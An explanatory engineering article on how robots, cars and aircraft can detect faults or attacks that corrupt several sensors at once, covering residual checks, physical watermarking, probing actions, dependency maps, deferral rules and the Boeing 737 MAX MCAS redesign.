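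*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the argument to systems whose readings are a nonlinear function of the state, y = h(x) + e. It treats the physically possible readings as a curved surface inside the much larger space of all conceivable readings. A residual measures how far the actual readings lie from that surface, so a fault that moves them along it, from one physically possible state to another, leaves the residual small.

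They apply the same reasoning to learned detectors such as autoencoders, networks that compress a set of readings and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder raises an alarm when its reconstruction is poor, so it too checks whether the readings fit together. It might also flag a possible state that was rare in its training data, but it would do so whether or not the system was really in that state.

### What checking over time adds

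The proof concerns static monitors, which check readings taken at a single moment. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that it is easy to design false readings that escape these monitors. It is much harder to escape dynamic monitors, which also use the equations that govern how the system changes. The second part of the work (2012) shows that, to escape a dynamic monitor, the readings must match those of a fault-free run that began from a different state at every moment.

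When the camera and the radar freeze together, their distance readings agree, but a wheel sensor can still reveal the fault because the wheels are turning while the measured distance stays the same.

If both sensors instead overstate the distance by 8 m, their readings shrink at the right speed and match those from a fault-free approach that started 8 m farther away, so the dynamic monitor detects no fault. The car would hit the obstacle with both sensors still showing 8 m.

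### How a learned predictor absorbs slow drift

An agent with a learned world model also checks readings over time by comparing them with the model's predictions, but those predictions are based partly on earlier readings from the same sensors. If the readings drift slowly enough, the predictions drift with them.

Suppose that at each check the model corrects its estimate by a fraction K of the residual, and that between checks the readings drift by an amount δ. Each check adds δ to the residual and removes K times its current size. The residual stops growing when the two are equal:

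K × r = δ, so r = δ / K

Suppose the car follows a lorry at a steady 42 m, with ten checks a second and K = 0.2. A shared fault makes both the camera's and the radar's distance readings drift upwards by 0.5 m per second, or 0.05 m per check. The residual settles at 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25 m. After 16 seconds both sensors read about 50 m, and the model predicts 49.75 m. A sudden 8 m fault would have produced an 8 m residual at the first check, but the drift reaches the same error while the residual stays at or below 0.25 m, well within the camera's 2 m of noise. A cumulative sum would miss the drift too, because its usual allowance of half a standard deviation, about 1 m, is larger than the residual.

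A more capable model may do worse here, because a model that can follow real changes can also follow sensor errors that look like them. If it estimates the lorry's speed as well, it can fit the drift as a lorry slowly pulling away, and the average residual falls to zero.

An agent that keeps whichever inputs surprise its world model least, as in the method of Zollicoffer and colleagues, can therefore reject a healthy sensor and keep faulty ones. Suppose three equally precise sensors measure a distance, and two of them drift together until they read 9 m too long. A model that has followed the average of all three now predicts a distance 6 m too long. The faulty readings are 3 m from this prediction and the healthy one is 6 m away. If surprise grows with the square of this gap, the healthy sensor is four times as surprising as either faulty one.

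Their procedure first tries removing the most surprising sensor, which here is the healthy one. If the agent drops it, the estimate moves the rest of the way to the faulty pair. The agent may instead keep all three sensors, because their average is close to what the model predicts, but its estimate is then still 6 m wrong. The A321's computers had the same problem because they compared three angles with their mean.

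These conclusions about drift and coherent false readings are deductions from how the method works. The experiments did not test them, because the injected faults were mostly visible disturbances. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that surprise rises with the intensity of injected noise, but a coherent fault need not add noise. They also expect the cause of a disturbance to affect some inputs more than others.

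That expectation is weaker for some of the agents the method covers. Their "sensors" can be several representations of the same raw data, such as a camera image and a map of the scene that software derives from it. If the camera froze, both would freeze and still agree.

### When someone causes the fault deliberately

An accidental fault takes the form Hc only if its cause happens to affect all the right readings, but an attacker can create that pattern deliberately. Liu and colleagues simulated such attacks on standard models of power grids. In the largest model, changing one estimated quantity usually required falsifying only about ten of the 1,122 meters. The other meters gave no protection because that quantity has little or no effect on their readings. The attacker would need to know the grid's layout and have access to the right meters, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither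 is easy to get.

Satellite navigation has a similar problem. A receiver uses the travel times of satellite signals to calculate four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. With eight satellites in view, it has four spare measurements for a residual check, and a single faulty satellite will usually conflict with the other seven. In spoofing, someone transmits counterfeit signals that lead the receiver to a false position. Counterfeits of all eight signals can enter through the receiver's one antenna, and if they all fit the same false position, the residuals stay small.

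A false satellite position can cause errors in the inertial navigation that might otherwise expose it. An inertial unit tracks movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes and receives no outside signal that anyone could fake. But its errors build up, so navigation software normally corrects it with satellite positions and uses the differences to estimate the unit's small biases. If the satellite position is false, the software may adjust the readings of an accelerometer that was already right.

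The position error can then keep growing after the false signal ends. A wrong bias correction of 0.01 m/s² produces an error of ½ × 0.01 × t², which is 18 m after one minute and 450 m after five, if nothing else corrects it. During the spoofing, the two systems would have agreed more and more closely, because an inertial unit is no longer an independent check once the satellite receiver is used to adjust it.

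An attacker can mislead a car's perception in several ways. A false image shown only to the camera will normally conflict with the lidar, so a car that compares the two may detect the deception. An object that both detectors fail to recognise creates no conflict, because both report an empty road. If a network has learned to rely almost entirely on its camera, misleading the camera may be enough, whatever the lidar measures. The simulated adversary that Shi and colleagues trained against merging vehicles does not test coordinated deception, because those vehicles have no second sensor for observing their neighbours.

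When an agent runs entirely in software, information from all its sources may pass through one layer. Drasar (2022), in *Perception of the Environment*, considers a program that defends a computer by querying the operating system to find out what is running. If an intruder has altered the system functions that handle those queries, every query will return the same false picture. Drasar concludes that no amount of redundancy would help and that only indirect evidence might reveal the intruder.

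Defences against coordinated false readings remain incomplete. Xiao and Weng call for protection that goes beyond testing whether measurements are consistent. An older idea is to inject a small test signal and check whether the sensors respond. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that this can expose an attacker who replays old recordings. But they prove that it does not improve detection of an attacker who knows the whole system and its state at every moment, though few real attackers would know this much.

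Attacks can also enter through the commands sent to a machine. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) describes "zero-dynamics" attacks, which exploit internal motions that never appear in the measured outputs, so a monitor based on output residuals cannot detect them. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) proposes running an auxiliary system alongside the real one, designed so that the same attack must disturb the auxiliary system's output. Both papers concern industrial control theory, and neither shows how to protect a car whose camera and lidar have missed the same object.

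## How a shared upstream fault can be detected

An agent can detect a shared fault only if the fault does not affect some observation that depends on the real situation, or if the false readings violate a constraint that fault-free readings always satisfy.

The proof about undetectable faults extends from sensor readings to everything the agent can record, including its own commands and any stored map. If a fault makes all these records identical to those from a fault-free run in some other possible situation, no detector can distinguish the two runs.

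An outside observation does not guarantee detection. It must also have a known link to the suspect readings, and any mismatch must be large enough to stand out from noise. For example, a thermometer keeps working when the radar's clock fails, but it cannot reveal the fault because the agent cannot use temperature to check distance.

Drasar's defending program is a good test of the condition, because an intruder has altered the system functions that answer its every query. The fault does not affect a router that the intruder does not control, so the router may record traffic that the machine's own list of connections omits. Drasar suggests that defenders on several machines could share what they observe. The false answers might also conflict with a known rule, such as how long a standard calculation takes on an idle machine. If the machine appears idle but the calculation takes twice as long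 as usual, something is using the processor. The program must time the calculation with an outside clock, though, because the intruder may also have altered the function that reports the time.

### Readings that should have changed

The simplest rule is that a reading should change when the thing it measures does. Software can apply this rule to each sensor separately, so it works even if every sensor has frozen. Boeing's vane monitors do this, and *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, presents such checks as a remedy when several sensors share a problem.

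The lift formula shows how large the expected change can be. In level flight at constant weight, the angle of attack, measured from the angle at which the wing produces no lift, is inversely proportional to the dynamic pressure. Suppose the wing produces no lift at −2° and the vanes read 4.2°, 6.2° above that angle. If the aircraft speeds up until the dynamic pressure is 20% higher, that difference should fall to 6.2 / 1.2 ≈ 5.2°, and the vanes should read 3.2°. Two vanes frozen near 4.2°, like those on the A321, would still agree with each other but would read about 1° too high.

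In steady cruise the correct angle hardly changes, so this check cannot distinguish a frozen vane from a working one. It also cannot detect a constant offset.

The threshold can make such a check useless. Ziegler and colleagues tried a detector that counts how many of a walking robot's readings are more than two standard deviations from their healthy values at the same point in the gait. They set its threshold at the highest count from any healthy calibration run, and it raised no alarms in the faulty runs, even though the robot failed to walk properly in most of them. They tested no other threshold, so a lower one might have worked.

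### Relations between different quantities

Physical relations can expose a shared fault when it affects one quantity but not a related one. Geissler and colleagues, who monitor roads with roadside sensors, treat an object as implausible if it is less than 2 m long and wide but moves faster than 20 m per second. If a shared clock ran at half its proper rate, the software would calculate double the true speed of every object. A cyclist riding at 11 m per second would appear to move at 22 m per second and fail the check, but a van travelling at 15 m per second would appear to move at 30 m per second and still pass because of its size.

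They also compare each object's position with a digital map of the road. Their software multiplies its belief in the object by

e^(−D/3.5)

where D is the object's distance from the nearest stretch of road in metres, and 3.5 m is a typical lane width.

This could reveal the crooked calibration target from the table of shared causes. Suppose a workshop aligns a car's camera and radar to a target that is 3° off. At 50 m, both sensors place a vehicle 2.6 m too far to the same side, so they agree with each other. If the vehicle is in the middle of the outermost lane, it appears 0.9 m off the road and the factor is 0.78. At 100 m, it appears 3.5 m off the road and the factor is 0.37. One such vehicle might really have left the road, but a long series of vehicles displaced to the same side would suggest a sensor fault.

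The map would not expose the 8 m error in the running example, because on a straight road a lorry that appears 8 m too far ahead is still on the road. The check also loses its value if the car uses the same misaligned sensors to locate itself on the map.

### Probing with a small movement

When nothing is changing, the agent can make a small movement whose effect it can predict, then check whether each sensor responds correctly.

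*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot arm that used touch to detect a camera error while fitting pegs into a board. The robot found the centre of one hole by touch and compared its position with the one from the wrist camera. The camera's positions were off by 6.4 mm in one direction and 0.8 mm in the other. The robot corrected its positions for all the holes by these amounts, and the next peg went in at the first attempt. Touch could reveal the error because a camera fault does not affect touch readings. It would be less useful for detecting a biased joint sensor, because the robot probably needs the joint angles to calculate both positions.

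Probing can also expose a half-second delay shared by the camera and radar. At 10 m per second, this delay makes both distance readings 5 m too long. The error equals the delay multiplied by the speed, so it shrinks when the car slows down.

If the car slows to 8 m per second, the error falls from 5 m to 4 m, so the measured distance shrinks by 1 m more than the car has travelled according to the wheel sensor. This 1 m mismatch is too small to notice from one combined estimate before the car slows and one after, because the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 1.26 m. If the car brakes to a stop, the mismatch is 5 m, or about four standard deviations.

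If the wheel sensor's readings are also half a second late, they match the distance readings again. The car's own brake command is then the only record the fault doesn't affect. After that command, every sensor would register the braking half a second later than normal.

Braking would never reveal a constant 8 m error in both sensors, so the car would need a different outside observation. For example, it could creep forward until a short-range parking sensor detected the obstacle.

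### A secret signal in the commands

Physical watermarking is the formal version of probing. Mo and Sinopoli's *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009) is an early paper on it. In a replay attack, someone records a sensor's output during normal operation and plays it back later, while the machine does something else. To detect this, the controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. A recording can then be distinguished from live readings because it contains the machine's response to an older signal instead of the current one.

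*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) gives a one-variable version:

yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·(uₜ + eₜ) + wₜ

Here y is the quantity being controlled, u is the normal command, e is the secret signal (the watermark), and w is ordinary noise. The constants a and b describe how the machine behaves. If the sensor reports z, the residual is

rₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₁ − a·zₜ − b·(uₜ + eₜ)

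With an honest sensor, z equals y and only the noise w is left, which has nothing to do with the watermark. In a replay, z contains an old watermark e′ and old noise w′. If the old commands were similar to the present ones, the residual becomes

r ≈ w′ + b·(e′ − e)

When a sensor replays a recording, the current watermark appears in the residual with a minus sign. As *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out, this makes the residual correlate with the watermark, which a statistical test can detect. A frozen sensor would produce the same correlation, because its reading does not respond to the watermark either. The test doesn't compare sensors, so it still works when all of them replay recordings from the same moment. It does not detect a constant offset.

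*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies watermarking to a learned agent. In simulation, a neural network uses colour and depth images and the robot's joint readings to move a robot arm towards a target while avoiding a moving human arm. No equation predicts the next image, so a second network learns to predict a compressed, 64-number version of it from the current image and the watermarked commands. The detector accumulates the differences between predicted and actual images and updates the probability of an attack. A separate learned policy chooses the strength of the watermark.

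The detector caught 29 of 30 replays, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, but caught none without a watermark. In a separate test, the robot stopped when the probability of an attack stayed high. Stopping reduced the number of runs in which the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm from 20 of 30 to none.

The detector also raised an alarm in 6 of 30 runs with no attack. At that rate, if 1 run in 1,000 contained a replay, only about 1 alarm in 200 would be real. Parameshwaran and colleagues assumed that the joint readings were trustworthy. They did not report comparing those readings with the arm's position in the image, which might have exposed some replays without needing a watermark.

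### Predicting what each fault would do

The agent can predict what it would observe under each possible fault instead of waiting for a contradiction. It can then choose the action for which these predictions differ most. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this without extra sensors.

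One study simulated a spacecraft that uses a single camera to find its position relative to an asteroid, with three possible faults: a scene that moves too fast for the camera, a broken lens, and lighting that hides most of the surface. The software computes six test results from the images and the estimated motion, including the number of recognisable points, the sharpness, and how far points have moved between frames. For each fault, the study sampled 30 scenarios to estimate the distribution of the test results. For example, fast motion and bad lighting both leave few recognisable points, but fast motion raises the motion scores while bad lighting hardly affects them.

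After each action u, the software updates the probability wᵢ of fault i using Bayes' rule:

new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × p(test results | action u, fault i)

To choose the action, the software scores how far apart the predicted test results are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each fault's score is the sum of its divergences from the healthy results and from the results of the other faults. The software weights these scores by the current probabilities, subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the planned path, and searches for the action with the highest total.

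In the running example, the car's action affects how easily the delay and offset faults can be told apart. While the car drives at a steady speed, a shared half-second delay and a shared 5 m offset would produce the same readings. If it slows by 2 m per second, the predicted mismatches with the wheel sensor differ by 1 m, and the divergence is 1² / (2 × 1.6) ≈ 0.3. If it stops, they differ by 5 m, and the divergence is 5² / (2 × 1.6) ≈ 7.8. An observed mismatch of 4.6 m after stopping would be about 700 times as likely under the delay as under the offset.

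With severe faults, every method Han and colleagues tried, including fixed thresholds, identified the cause within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only the version that chose its own actions succeeded. Random movements did worse, so the benefit came from choosing informative ones. The evidence is limited because it comes from three simulated cases at two levels of severity.

Han and colleagues assume that only one fault is present at a time. Their method can still cover shared faults, because engineers can enter a shared cause as one hypothesis and predict its effect on every sensor. Their tests did not include a shared fault, since the spacecraft had only one camera. The method also needs a complete list of faults, because it would attribute the effects of an unlisted cause to whichever listed fault predicts the most similar results.

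### Changes that begin together

Independent faults rarely start at the same time. Suppose each of two sensors develops a fault once in 1,000 hours, and 5% of these faults have a shared cause that affects both sensors at once. Two unrelated faults would begin within a second of each other about once in 2 billion hours, while a shared cause would affect both sensors about once in 20,000 hours. If both sensors change abruptly within a second of each other because of a fault, a shared cause is about 100,000 times as likely as a coincidence.

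The change may be real, since every distance sensor should respond at once when a car cuts in. Physical limits can help distinguish a real change from a shared fault. If both distance readings jump by 8 m in a tenth of a second, the obstacle would have to be moving at 80 m per second relative to the car.

Records of possible causes can then help to find the right one. Let Fᵢ and Fⱼ equal 1 when sensors i and j fail and 0 otherwise, and let Z be a possible shared cause, such as low supply voltage. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* splits the covariance between the failures into two parts:

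Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) = mean of Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ | Z) + Cov(mean of Fᵢ given Z, mean of Fⱼ given Z)

Measuring the voltage can help show why two sensors often fail together. If their failures are unrelated both when the voltage is normal and when it is low, the voltage accounts for the link. If their failures are still related at normal voltage, there must be another cause.

This approach misses faults that have no clear beginning, such as slow drift. It also depends on the length of the time window. The A321's vanes froze about a minute apart, so with a one-second window, the approach would have treated the faults as unrelated.

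### Tracing inputs to their origins

A dependency map lists what each input relies on. It does not detect a fault, but it shows which agreements between sensors are good evidence. A simple map for a car might look like this:

| Input | Clock | Power | Calibration | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | A | 1 | Workshop target | Vision network |
| Radar | A | 2 | Workshop target | Echo filter |
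| Lidar | B | 2 | Factory setting | Echo filter |

If the camera and radar agree, it is unlikely that one of them has worn out. But their agreement is no evidence that clock A is right, because both use it, so the two readings should count as one when checking for a clock fault.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* measures this as the smallest number of root faults that together could reach enough voters to decide the result. In a two-out-of-three vote among these sensors, that number is 1, because clock A alone reaches two of them. Power supply 2, the workshop target and the echo filter each reach two as well. Giving the radar its own clock would still leave three other shared components to separate.

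The paper proves that adding voters cannot raise this number if the votes required stay the same, because any fault that reaches enough voters still reaches them after others join. Learning more about the system can lower the number but cannot raise it. For example, if two reviewers query different services, misleading both seems to take two separate faults. If both services turn out to read the same database, one fault there can mislead both reviewers.

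*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that adding a second copy of the same model can help very little. When two AI agents used the same model, one failed in 39.4% of missions and the other in 37.2%. Both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did, compared with about 24% if their failures had been independent. Using models from different vendors reduced the correlation between failures but did not eliminate it.

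If a map of the inputs' causes omits a component that two inputs share, those inputs look more independent than they are. The map also shows which inputs a fault could reach, which may be more than the fault actually corrupts.

### Watching calibration and timing

Small errors in alignment and timing can build up for months without setting off an alarm, so the software should track them continuously. One way is to average the gap between two sensors at different speeds:

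average gap = offset + delay × speed

If the camera's readings are a tenth of a second older than the radar's, the two sensors' readings differ by 1 m at 10 m per second and by 3 m at 30 m per second. A 1 m calibration offset makes them differ by 1 m at both speeds. If the noise is independent, an average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.22 m, so the two faults are easy to tell apart.

Comparing sensors with each other reveals only how they differ. Detecting an error they share requires an outside reference, such as a map of the road. Geissler and colleagues simulated twelve radars along 600 m of highway and turned one of them by a few degrees. The vehicles it tracked seemed to leave the road, and the software's confidence that they existed fell over roughly the next 100 m. The turned radar also missed more of the vehicles that its neighbours reported. To separate the fault from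 ordinary variation, the software compared five-second averages with those from a healthy network.

They assumed a single faulty radar. If an installation error had rotated all twelve radars, none would have had a healthy neighbour, but the map would still have shown traffic leaving the road.

Because automatic correction can hide a fault, the software should log the total correction. If a radar needs a slightly larger adjustment every week, either its mount or the reference is moving.

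### Injecting one cause into several sensors

Engineers can test all these methods by creating faults deliberately. To test whether a method detects shared faults, they should simulate the cause once and calculate how it changes the reading of every sensor it affects. Choosing a separate random fault for each sensor tests whether the method detects independent faults instead.

Suppose engineers test the 3-sigma check on the gap between the camera and radar by injecting errors of 8 m.

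| Injected fault | Alarms per check |
|---|---|
| One sensor reads 8 m too long | 72% |
| Each sensor reads 8 m too long or too short, chosen separately | 50% |
| One cause makes both read 8 m too long | 0.3% |

The last figure is the false-alarm rate for a car with no faults. A laboratory that tested only single faults would find the detector fairly good. Testing faults in both sensors at once would also miss the weakness if each sensor's error were chosen separately.

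The dependency map shows which causes to inject, and each cause calls for its own outside observation.

| Cause | Effect to simulate | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Late clock | All readings are old by the same amount | The delayed response to a brake command |
| Crooked calibration target | Both sensors' angles shift together | Traffic that appears to leave the mapped road |
| Voltage drop | Both sensors restart and repeat their last reading | Constant distances while the wheels turn |
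| Faulty echo filter | Radar and lidar lose the same object | The camera |

Several 2026 experiments with learned agents come close to this kind of test. In their replay, Parameshwaran and colleagues corrupted colour and depth together, but both came from one camera stream and the joint readings stayed correct.

In *Geometry of Uncertainty*, Reichlin, Pacciarelli and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on clean data and then corrupted up to two of three inputs. In the object-handling tasks, these inputs were colour images, depth images and point clouds (sets of measured points in space). The agent predicts its next internal state, then weights each input by the inverse of its distance from that prediction. They report that the agent kept high scores and outperformed the alternatives. But they assume that noise affects each input independently, so the result does not show what would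 happen if one cause moved two inputs in the same direction. If the prediction drifted with those two inputs, the healthy input would get the least weight, as with the surprise-based agent.

*Failing Gracefully* (2026) presents a fault injector for robots whose listed faults include power failures as well as noisy and drifting sensors. Power is an obvious shared cause, and an injector of this kind could apply one voltage drop to every sensor on the same supply. None of these three works tests a single cause that corrupts physically separate sensors, so there is little direct evidence of how learned agents cope with one. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit could produce the individual effects, but an engineer would have to make them match across sensors.

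### What probing and false alarms cost

A watermark disturbs the machine, and a stronger watermark disturbs it more. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) derives a limit on how much a watermark can degrade control in nonlinear machines. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) shows how to choose the watermark that best balances detection and control.

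The table illustrates this balance for the one-variable example. It shows how long the average correlation in a replay takes to reach three standard errors, assuming b = 1 and ten checks a second.

| Watermark's standard deviation, relative to the noise | Added variance at each step | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 16 s |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.4 s |
| 1 | 100% | 2.7 s |

A weak watermark may be fine for a chemical tank that changes over hours, but a car moving at 10 m per second would travel 160 m before the weakest watermark here revealed a replay. Larger probes have their own dangers. Braking to a full stop separates a delay from an offset very well, but on a motorway the car could be hit from behind.

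Each extra check also produces false alarms. Six independent tests with thresholds of 3 standard deviations would produce about 580 an hour, compared with 97 for one test. To bring the total back to 97, each threshold would have to rise to about 3.5 standard deviations, which would make the tests less sensitive to real faults.

An agent can save effort by running passive checks continuously and probing only when they detect something unusual. Han and colleagues' software balances the information from an action against its drawbacks, and the learned policy of Parameshwaran and colleagues adjusts the watermark to the current probability of an attack. But passive checks miss the most dangerous shared faults, so they would never trigger a probe for them. The agent therefore also needs to probe on a schedule, when a small movement is safe, or use movements it has to make anyway. For example, a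 car can check whether its sensors respond as they should each time it brakes.

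## When to defer, and to what

An agent that suspects one of its sources is wrong still has to act in the next tenth of a second. Deferring means letting something other than the policy acting on its primary source choose the action. The options differ in how quickly they work and what they require.

| Option | In the running example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the checking source | Use the radar's distance | The radar may be the faulty sensor |
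| Coast on a prediction | Start from the last distance on which both sensors agreed and subtract the distance travelled | The prediction soon goes out of date |
| Take the cautious action | Brake as if the nearer reading were right | Some problems have no cautious action |
| Switch off the affected function | Turn off automatic speed control and leave the rest running | The machine must be able to manage without it |
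| Stop safely | Pull over | There may be nowhere safe to stop |
| Call a person | Ask the driver to take over | People need time to respond |

How long an agent can rely on its predictions depends on what it is predicting. If the obstacle is stationary and the wheel sensor's speed is wrong by 0.5 m per second, the predicted distance is off by 2 m after four seconds, which is no worse than the camera's normal noise. If the obstacle is a lorry that starts braking at 5 m/s², the predicted distance is 2 m too long after 0.9 seconds and 10 m too long after two.

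### Comparing the expected losses

The agent should defer when acting on its current belief has a higher expected loss than the fallback. In case two, the camera reads 54 m and the radar 42 m. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. It must start braking within 0.1 seconds if the obstacle is 42 m away, but can wait 0.7 seconds if the obstacle is 54 m away.

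Let p be the probability that the nearer distance is right, L the loss from a collision and c the cost of braking needlessly. Keeping speed has an expected loss of p × L, and braking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c. The car should therefore brake if

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + L)

If needless braking has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 1,000, the threshold for braking is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In case two, p is about 50%, so the expected loss is about 500 for keeping speed and about 0.5 for braking.

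The agent can make this choice without knowing which sensor is faulty or having accurate fault probabilities. Braking would still be clearly right if the true value of p were 5% instead of 50%. The car compares what would happen at 42 m and at 54 m, so it doesn't use the mean of 48 m.

The result depends on how many times worse a collision is than needless braking, and someone has to choose that number. If a collision were only ten times as bad, as it might be for a slow warehouse robot with soft bumpers, the threshold would be 9%.

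### When disagreements are frequent

The same rule can make a car unusable. Suppose its sensors disagree 20 times an hour about whether something is close ahead, and something is there in 1% of these cases. That is ten times the threshold, so the car brakes at every disagreement, about once every three minutes, and 99% of the time nothing is there.

Under the assumed harms, braking is still the right choice. Over 100 disagreements, braking does 99 units of harm and ignoring them does 1,000. But the calculation assigns the same harm to each needless stop, however many there are. A driver who has sat through 20 in an hour may switch the system off, and each stop adds to the risk of being hit from behind. If these effects raise the harm of a needless stop to 20 units, the threshold for braking rises to about 2%. Under the rule, the car would then keep its speed and hit something about once every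 five hours.

Such a car needs better detectors, or a third source that can settle most of the disagreements before the rule applies, because no choice of threshold can fix the problem. For example, if a lidar also reports a clear road and this lowers the probability of an obstacle from 1% to 0.01%, the car can safely keep going.

False alarms add up, so a car that brakes whenever its camera, radar or lidar detects a danger will brake unnecessarily three times as often as a car with one sensor, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls treating a dangerous situation as safe a "miss" and treating a safe situation as dangerous a "ghost". It counts both as mistakes that affect safety, although ghosts are sometimes thought to affect only comfort.

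### Problems without a safe direction

Braking for the nearer reading works because braking unnecessarily does much less harm than failing to brake when needed. Many problems have no such safe choice. If an aircraft's nose is too high, the wing may stall, but pushing the nose down near the ground may cause a crash. When one angle-of-attack vane reads 74.5° and the other 15.3°, neither reading is the cautious one to follow.

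When sensors disagree, switching off the function that uses the reading may be the best choice. Peter Lemme argues in Satcom Guru that doing nothing is safer than acting on bad data. Two sensors are enough for this, because the software does not have to identify which one is wrong.

Switching off a function only works if the machine can do without it. A car is still drivable without automatic speed control, but a walking robot that switches off its balance controller falls over, so it needs another way to stay upright or lower itself to the ground.

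### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX can usually do without MCAS, the automatic function involved in its two crashes. According to a review of the redesign by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the MAX has larger engines than the previous model, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS makes it feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop.

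The original version of MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack vane. It could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5° at 0.27° per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. The pilots could counter it with electric switches on the control wheel, but releasing a switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the vane still read high. Each command started from the stabiliser's current position, and after several, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

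The redesigned software compares the two vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with a related function that adjusts the stabiliser as speed changes. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow on opposite sides of the nose. A much lower threshold would have switched the functions off on flights with no sensor fault. The gaps on the two accident flights were about 20° and 59°, so either would have triggered the new monitor.

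The response depends on whether the computers can identify which vane has failed. If a wire breaks, the unit that processes the vane's signal detects it and marks the data as invalid, and MCAS keeps running on the other vane's data. A bent or miscalibrated vane still sends data that look valid. Indonesia's investigators found that the replacement vane on the first aircraft to crash had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Comparing two vanes doesn't show which one has a fault like that, so the software switches MCAS off.

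When the vanes differ by less than 5.5°, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous output. For example, if the previous output was 3° and one vane stays at 3° while the other swings between 1° and 6°, the output stays at 3°. A small oscillation in one vane therefore has little effect.

Boeing also limited the damage that a wrong decision can do. MCAS can now make only one nose-down command each time the measured angle rises past its threshold, and a separate limit stops it before the pilots lose the ability to control the nose with the column. These limits reduce L in the decision rule, so safety depends less on the comparison, which would miss two vanes stuck at nearly the same angle. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, but two failures with a shared cause would not be independent.

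### The requirements in 2026

US law requires more than this redesign. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents of both. Boeing's new vane monitors are meant to meet the first requirement. For the second, Boeing describes a switch that turns off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A faulty vane set off the stick shaker in both accidents, and Canada's regulator found that the constant noise and shaking made it harder for pilots to fly safely.

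The deadlines run from the FAA's approval of the 737-10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). New 737 MAX aircraft must therefore have both features from October 2027, and aircraft already in service must have them from October 2029. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) confirms that the FAA required the enhanced system on the 737-10 before approving it. Until October 2029, airlines may fly older MAX aircraft that have only the comparison and the limits from 2020.

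### How well people take over

Three crews faced a faulty vane and the original MCAS in flight, and only one landed at its destination. That crew, flying the first aircraft on the flight before it crashed, used two cut-out switches to stop the stabiliser motor. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no warning could work out the problem and follow the existing procedure. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised version of that procedure, and the second aircraft crashed four months later.

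Three crews are far too few to give a success rate, but they show that one success proved little. The failure was also harder to recognise than a simple runaway motor, because the bad vane produced a false stall warning and wrong airspeed and altitude readings at the same time. The message that the vanes disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Even the A321 crew, who recovered, needed outside advice to end the problem.

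After the second crash, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The same requirement makes sense for cars. In case two, a driver who takes two seconds to respond travels 40 m in that time, which is the car's whole stopping distance. A person can therefore be the fallback only for decisions that can wait, so the car has to start braking by itself and then hand over to the driver.

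### Learning when to defer

An engineer can write the decision rule by hand, or training can produce it. In learning to defer, the network has an extra output, d, which is 0 when the agent acts for itself and 1 when it hands over. The loss for each training example is

loss = (1 − d) × ℓ_agent + d × (ℓ_fallback + c)

ℓ_agent and ℓ_fallback are the losses from the agent's action and the fallback's action, and c is the penalty for handing over, such as for the delay. (This c is different from the penalty for needless braking.) Training usually lets d vary smoothly between 0 and 1 so that it can be adjusted gradually. The total loss is lowest if the agent defers whenever its expected loss exceeds the fallback's expected loss plus c.

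The table uses invented figures, with a human driver as the fallback and c = 1.

| Conditions | Agent's expected loss | Driver's expected loss, plus c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Act |
| Low sun | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Defer |
| Heavy snow | 8 | 9 + 1 = 10 | Act |

A simpler system might defer whenever its own expected loss is above 4. It would then also hand over in heavy snow, where the driver does even worse. Learning to defer avoids this because it accounts for the fallback's weaknesses. In snow, a safe stop would probably be better than letting either one drive, and designers can add it as another option with its own loss.

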